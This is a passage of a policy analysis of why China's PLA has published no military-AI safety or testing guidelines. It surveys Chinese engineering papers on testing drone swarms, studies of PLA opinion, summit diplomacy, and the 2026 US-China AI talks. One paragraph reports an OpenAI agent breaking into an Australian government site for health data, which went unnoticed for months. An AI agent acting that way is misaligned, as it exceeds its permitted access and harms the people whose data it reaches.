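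The clearest Chinese account of the swarm problem is *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (2025), by He, Shu and colleagues, who are standards specialists at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment. They write that a swarm's abilities are not simply the sum of its drones' abilities, because the drones coordinate without a central controller and the group can behave in ways that no single drone does. Traditional tests cannot measure this and are also slow and expensive.

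CETC's 96-drone Atlas system would be near the bottom of the medium-sized range, which He and colleagues set at 64 to 256 drones. Even 96 drones form 4,560 pairs, and in any pair the drones might lose contact or one might pass the other a wrong label. Wang Jingyu and colleagues (2025), most of them at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, write that combat trials of swarms are so costly and time-consuming that testers must plan them carefully. They propose a method for finding the trial plan that best balances cost against mission reliability.

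He and colleagues propose to save money by connecting real drones, human-operated simulators and computer models in one exercise. A few real drones could then fly as part of a much larger simulated swarm. They accept that simulation still cannot fully reproduce swarm tactics, and they also want flight trials with small, cheap drones.

### What did Chinese experts say in 2020–2022?

Bresnick's study is the fullest record of Chinese opinion on these problems, but those opinions are now at least four years old. Bresnick searched the CNKI database for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI terms with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI.

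People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or other government bodies, so the criticism of the military came largely from insiders.

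The authors wrote that the standardization of intelligent weapons was still at an early stage. Some said that developers were building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. Several called for common standards on algorithms, data and the testing of intelligent weapons. Much of this was about making equipment work together, because different developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions". A standard format for drone data links, for example, would help with that problem but would not make the drones safer.

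The complaints about testing concerned safety more directly. Authors wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, that trials were expensive and could themselves be dangerous, and that a system's intelligence was hard to measure. They recommended standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, better simulation, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment.

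Many also worried that people could not explain or predict the decisions of military AI, and that it might attack civilians or friendly forces or escalate a crisis. These authors generally still wanted the PLA to develop the technology, partly because they thought it offered a chance to catch up with the US military.

Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves as China's political system tightens, and that censors could remove whole publications. Bresnick also counts recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. If an engineer wrote that China should build standard test datasets for missiles, Bresnick took this to mean that China lacked good ones. That is a sensible way to read cautious authors, though engineers also recommend improving things that already work.

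Self-censorship would make the PLA's problems look smaller than they are, but other pressures would make them look larger. A researcher who proposes a new standard has a reason to call the old ones inadequate, since this justifies the paper and perhaps the next grant. Many of the authors also had no access to classified projects. The study doesn't report how many articles made each complaint, so it shows that these concerns were acceptable enough to publish, but not how common they were.

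### Have the complaints gone away?

Concern about unreliable AI was still common in official publications in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (US National Defense University Press, 2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published that year, 132 of which mentioned intelligentization. He found warnings about weapons escaping human control, biased training data and unintended escalation. Some articles added that methods that work on civilian data may fail in war because battlefield data is mostly unlabelled and full of deception. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI".

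Takagi also recounts a more optimistic argument that new forms of warfare might make many of today's military problems irrelevant, just as cars solved London's serious horse manure problem by replacing horses. An officer who believes this has less reason to spend years on a test standard for current AI.

RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100 PLA-linked articles, covering January 2024 to July 2025. It found that a shortage of real-world data was still a major complaint, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. PLA researchers proposed collecting more data, generating synthetic data and standardizing how different systems take measurements. They also worried about AI "hallucinations" and about errors so unlike human ones that users might overlook them.

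Missing test standards are not among the main complaints that RAND reports. This is only weak evidence that the PLA has solved the problem, because the researchers focused mainly on how the PLA wants to use AI in attacks and logistics. They also could read only the abstracts of some articles, and a complaint about standards is more likely to appear in the body.

The RAND and CSET studies also seem to disagree about escalation. The experts in Bresnick's CSET study worried about it a lot, whereas Wang and colleagues found little on escalation or uncontrolled AI in the PLA publications they read. They suggest PLA researchers may be uninterested, discuss these subjects only in restricted journals, or leave them to civilian experts. The choice of articles probably also explains part of the difference. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would favour authors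 who think about escalation, while most of RAND's journals are about engineering.

Technical papers on testing are better evidence on standards, and they show that the complaints continued into 2025. The record on swarms is the longest. In December 2020, Liang, Hou and colleagues wrote in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that swarms had gone far beyond what traditional military testing covered. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), who submitted their review in March 2022, complained of unclear measures, vague standards and backward methods. He and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet established a system of standards for testing swarms as a whole. Even the purpose of the tests was unclear to them, because research on how swarms would fight was not advanced enough.

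Several months after He and colleagues published this, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued its voluntary group standard on testing unmanned systems, which filled part of the gap. But the framework He and colleagues proposed has eleven classes of technical standard alone, including launch and recovery, joint attacks, and algorithm evaluation, and a single test procedure would not cover them all.

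A more worrying complaint is that the PLA's trials of some equipment amount only to performance tests in extreme conditions. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) make it in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法*, a paper on choosing measures for combat trials. For the example drone, this would mean checking that its camera still works at −30°C, but not whether a unit using the drone can find the right launchers in time. Cui and colleagues blame badly chosen measures, which a better standard could correct. They submitted the paper in April 2023, little more than a year after the PLA's new testing regulations took effect, so practice may have improved since. They do not say which equipment they mean or whether it uses AI.

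Software already in service has similar problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues write in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (2025) that the PLA has not issued standards or manuals for software support, the work of keeping software working and up to date after delivery. They add that live trials cover too few extreme and unusual conditions, so some faults appear only in combat. One warship's digital model can simulate the hardware but not the logic of the fire-control software, so it is a poor tool for checking an update.

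The same paper praises GJB 5000B, a military standard for judging how well an organisation develops and maintains software. It reports that thousands of defence firms are certified under it and that it has helped cut software defects by 20 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's complaint about missing standards, unless the complaint is that the units maintaining the software lack a standard like the one their suppliers have.

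Other papers still call for basic research. *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System* (Li Xinghua, Wu et al., 2025) recommends work on test standards and theory, and more training for testers. *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni et al., 2025), co-written by members of two PLA units, presents its method as a response to shortcomings in how the PLA assesses intelligent equipment. *Reliability Simulation Testing and Verification Technologies for Intelligent Systems* (Wang Zili, Gao et al., 2025) lists unsolved problems in modelling realistic missions and checking the results.

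Civilian researchers have the same difficulty. Li Mohan, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* that tests of AI for critical infrastructure lack real scenarios, even though a power grid operator has far more real data than an army at peace.

*Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how well a swarm keeps working under attack and to show which factors matter most. The Flight Test Establishment paper says that most AI results in aviation have not yet been comprehensively tested in real flight, but that China's equipment is now good enough to begin combining AI with flight tests. So by late 2025 the PLA could probably have written a usable standard for some kinds of AI, though perhaps not for large swarms.

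### Does unfinished science explain the silence?

The main objection is that other militaries published before they had solved these problems. The Pentagon adopted its AI principles in 2020, when it knew much less about testing AI than it does now. In February 2025 it released the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* publicly, without restriction, though Schmidt and Guertin still described a testing dilemma that September. A guidebook can list what engineers should consider and leave the error limits for later.

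The PLA also issues rules before it considers them final. The CMC's 2022 regulations on supervising procurement contracts were "interim", and the CMC could issue interim guidance on AI too. Even if the PLA does not yet know how to test a swarm of 500 drones, such guidance could require testers to test systems in fog and against decoys, keep test images separate from training images, and repeat key tests after an update.

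If a lack of technical means were the main obstacle to publishing test standards, we would expect standards for simple AI to appear first. Software that predicts when a lorry's engine will fail is much easier to test than a swarm, because mechanics can compare each prediction with what happens to the engine. Some PLA buyers already put numerical error limits for cameras and face recognition into their tenders. Yet the PLA is not known to have published a test standard even for these uses. Either it has not written one, for reasons other than technical difficulty, or it has written one and kept it private.

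Immature testing could still make the PLA more secretive. A standard with detailed tests for single drones and almost nothing on swarms would show an enemy where the PLA is least sure of its weapons. Officers might prefer to delay publishing until the standard is complete, but they would then be choosing to withhold a document they were able to write.

### Are the PLA's experts indifferent to safety?

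The complaints are good evidence that some people in the PLA care whether its AI is safe. Officers, weapons engineers and writers in the CMC's newspaper have warned about unreliable AI for years. Researchers at PLA institutions have also spent time and money on better methods. Wang and colleagues mention a framework from the PLA's Army Research Institute for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are.

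Part of this concern is about winning. A drone that wastes half its missiles on lorries is a bad weapon even to a commander who does not care about the lorry drivers. This gives the PLA a strong reason to test whether its weapons hit the right targets, but a weaker one to test for harm that has few consequences for it, such as mistaking an ambulance for a launcher in an area where it expects few witnesses. The writers Bresnick studied also mentioned civilian deaths, so military effectiveness was not their only concern.

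The people who write about testing are also seldom the ones who decide when a weapon enters service. An engineer can publish a careful paper on swarm trials while a procurement officer accepts a swarm after a demonstration in good weather. Cui and colleagues' criticism of combat trials suggests that this gap between published methods and practice existed for some equipment in 2023. Outsiders would need test plans or acceptance records from particular programmes to find out whether it still exists for AI, and the PLA does not publish them.

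## Does rivalry with the United States discourage publication?

The PLA has to assume that American analysts would study any AI guideline it published. Chinese leaders could worry that a guideline might reveal what their weapons can and cannot do, or commit China to limits that the United States could exploit. They could also worry that it might end uncertainty that helps China while it thinks it is behind.

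### What would American forces learn?

A test standard would help an enemy most if it included pass marks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the PLA requires the drone from the earlier examples to find 95 per cent of missile launchers in the open but only 70 per cent under netting at night. Without capturing a drone or spying on a trial, a US unit with 20 launchers would then know that a drone that barely passed would find about 19 of them in the open and 14 under netting at night. The unit could save about five launchers by keeping them under netting at night.

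The unit would gain nothing if it already hid its launchers under nets, as a careful unit would. The PLA could also publish the standard without the pass marks, which the Chinese group standards of 2025 mostly omit. An enemy would learn even less from an order naming the officer who must approve a new weapon. Fear of exposing weaknesses is a good reason to withhold numbers and some test conditions, but not to withhold everything.

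### Could the United States exploit a promise?

A precise public promise can help an enemy. If the PLA announced that its armed drones break off an attack whenever they lose their data link, American forces would know that they could stop an attack by jamming the link. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 carries less of this risk because it does not specify which weapons break off an attack and which request operator input.

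China might also fear being the only country to keep its promises. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter whose article Geopolitechs summarises, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both give up autonomous attacks and 1 point if neither does. If one side cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by refusing to give up the attacks, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3.

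This reasoning applies to limits on what weapons may do, but not to most testing rules. The PLA could require the drone to be tested in fog and be no worse off, because the testing makes it a better weapon even if the United States tests nothing.

### When does ambiguity help the weaker side?

China trails the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap, according to Yuan (2026) in *China and AI-Military Integration*. China may therefore not want the United States to know how well Chinese weapons work.

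Suppose American planners see a 50 per cent chance that China's drone swarms would work in a war. If the PLA published good test results and hid bad ones, the planners would learn to treat silence as a sign of failure. Because the PLA hides nearly all its results, their estimate stays at 50 per cent. This secrecy helps hide the weakness of a poor programme, but it also makes a strong one less of a deterrent.

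Ambiguity probably matters most to Chinese leaders with nuclear weapons. Yuan describes a concern in Beijing that American AI-enabled surveillance could find China's land- and sea-based nuclear launchers and threaten its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Publishing the weaknesses of China's early-warning software would add to that danger. But a general guideline on testing would not reveal where the launchers are or whether a swarm works.

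### When would publishing reassure a rival?

Xiao, a Chinese scholar and deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University, has argued for more openness. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) writes that US-China competition in AI has many features of a "security dilemma", in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure.

Uncertainty about intentions drives this process. If American planners do not know whether Chinese drones can attack without permission, they may assume the worst and build defences that fire automatically. That would give PLA planners a reason to automate more of their own forces. Xiao recommends competition based on transparency and predictability, with exchanges on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety principles and best practices.

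Openness calms fears of an accident better than fears of a planned attack. Proof that the PLA tests its stop commands would reassure an American officer worried about a stray drone, but an officer worried about an invasion of Taiwan would find well-tested Chinese drones more alarming than badly tested ones. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University adds that both countries hope new technology will change the present balance in their favour, which limits how far either can reassure the other.

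A promise of human control could backfire. If the PLA announced that a person approves every strike, and a faulty drone then hit an American ship, US commanders would have more reason to think someone had ordered the attack. China would need a fast, believable way to explain that its controls had failed.

The PLA could also reassure American officials through private briefings, without publishing anything. But a public rule is more convincing because it is harder to abandon quietly, and diplomats can cite it. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that an established policy on military AI lets American diplomats communicate clearly and with authority. Chinese diplomats have no public PLA rule to cite.

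| What the PLA might publish | What an enemy could gain | Could it reassure the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Almost nothing | A little, if the PLA's conduct fits them |
| A directive on approval and human control | Possibly how weapons behave when jammed | Yes, about unauthorised attacks |
| A test standard without pass marks | Some of the conditions the PLA tests | Yes, about accidents |
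| Pass marks and test results | Where weapons are likely to fail | Only if it fears malfunctions more than a planned attack |

### China's record at three summits

China has endorsed one of the three texts from a series of summits on responsible military AI. China and the United States both endorsed the first, a short, non-binding "call to action", at the summit in The Hague in February 2023, less than two weeks after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

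The Seoul blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed to a similar principle with Biden two months later. China therefore probably did not object to the principle itself, though it may have disliked the wording, the forum or other parts of the blueprint.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, called for governance frameworks based on broad consensus and for the UN to play a role.

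Jin's article in Beijing Daily gave fuller reasons for China's refusal. Jin wrote that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology early, and that it could entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed to preserve "strategic space" for its own research, development and deployment. Jin thought the United States had refused for a similar reason, to protect its lead and keep its position on autonomous weapons ambiguous.

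With the point about strategic space, Jin comes close to admitting that China wants to keep its options open. Jin is a journalist, not a negotiator, but a party newspaper is unlikely to print an explanation the government rejects. The complaint about vagueness is less convincing because China's own principle of human control is just as vague.

Outside analysts put more weight on who writes the rules. Sabine Mokry argues that China wants to be a "rule-shaper". If so, that would help explain why it prefers UN talks, where it can block a text, to summits led by American allies.

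Forty-eight other countries at A Coruña also did not sign the declaration, and few of them have a comparable rivalry with the United States. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence that rivalry keeps the PLA's rules private. Refusing to sign also did not prevent China from publishing a rule of its own.

### What have the official talks covered?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the year after Xi and Biden met in San Francisco. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV. The talks then stalled until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue.

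China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

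ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions the armed forces.

It is unclear whether the incident channel is running yet, or how it works. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood it was already running. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

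The talks may also cover testing. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This seems to refer to commercial models, because the PLA does not publicly release the models it uses in drones. China's commerce ministry also has no authority over the PLA's test methods.

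Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention its military use.

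Even Bessent's version is vague. One drone's attack on a launcher might not count as a "major" action, and a person can be involved in a decision without approving the target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of talks planned for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

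### What has the unofficial dialogue produced?

The Brookings Institution and CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had completed 14 rounds. Each side had also published project reports and three reports on AI terminology.

In September 2026, two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a dedicated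 military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Qi would limit such a hotline to finding out whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is local or spreading, leaving blame for later. Officials might use a short template to report the time window, the sector affected, how confident they are about who or what was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

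If a PLA drone strayed towards an American ship, the PLA could report that the drone had been off course since 14:10, that it had probably received false satellite signals, and that the unit had grounded its other drones. If American forces believed the message, they would know enough to hold their fire, but they would learn very little about how the drone recognises targets.

The PLA might not send the message in time. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline for drones would work only if the PLA authorised officers in advance to send a basic notice. The PLA would also need an internal rule on what counts as an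 AI incident. Evidence of such a rule would be more informative than another statement about human control.

A military must also notice an incident before reporting it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government site for health data. The company discovered the breach only in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, as 陈 recounts. A failure in a drone's AI model could go unnoticed for just as long.

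Sharing test practices is a more distant prospect. Qi suggests that the two countries might "perhaps even, in the future" share some in a limited way. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who is more cautious about military subjects, wants the governments to build first on principles they already accept rather than rush into military dialogues or technical cooperation, because trust is low and each side would struggle to verify the other's claims.

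They could reduce the risk by sharing their methods but not their results. For example, each could explain how it measures the time an operator needs to stop a drone, but keep the times secret. The 22 model practices described earlier show that Chinese and American experts can agree on methods at this level when they do not speak for their governments.

### Did China disclose more when relations improved?

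If rivalry were the main reason for the silence, China should have become more open as relations improved.

| Date | Relations and US policy | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Dispute over the balloon | Endorsed the call to action in The Hague |
| September 2024 | Official AI talks had begun | Declined the Seoul blueprint |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden met in Lima | Agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons |
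| February 2026 | The Pentagon had just ordered faster use of AI | Declined the A Coruña declaration, as the United States did |
| May to November 2026 | Three Trump–Xi meetings | Joined AI talks and agreed to an incident channel |

China endorsed one text when relations with the United States were very tense and rejected another after talks had begun, so its willingness to endorse a text did not follow the state of relations. The PLA is not known to have published an AI safety guideline during this period.

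This test has limits. The meetings took place in 2026, and the PLA could hardly have drafted and approved a new rule in response within a few months. The two countries also kept competing while they talked. The United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Relations may never have improved enough to affect publication, but that argument makes the rivalry explanation very hard to check.

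Looser American rules gave China less reason to bind itself alone, but also an easy chance to look more responsible than Washington. China responded by criticising the United States, and no PLA rule is known to have followed. In March its defence ministry spokesman attacked the Pentagon's plans for AI. In October CCTV retold a CNN story that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo, which CCTV described as nuclear material. PLA officers could see from such coverage how a rival uses news of a failure, though the story was about an exposed mistake, not a published safety rule.

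Other countries provide better evidence of whether rivalry discourages publication. The Pentagon published its ethical principles, revised directive and testing guidebook while it regarded China as its main competitor. The United States had less to hide if it believed it was ahead, but India trails China in military AI, has border disputes with both China and Pakistan, and still published an evaluation framework in 2024.

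Rivalry can even encourage a government to publish, to win other countries' support. CNAS notes that 54 other countries now support the framework that the United States launched in 2023, which reflects US principles for military AI. China has the same incentive at the UN.

Rivalry therefore explains secret pass marks and test results much better than it explains the lack of general principles for the PLA. Xi has already told the United States that AI must stay under human control. If the CMC repeated this as an order to its own officers, a drone that seemed to break it might embarrass the PLA, but the order would not help US forces defeat the drone.
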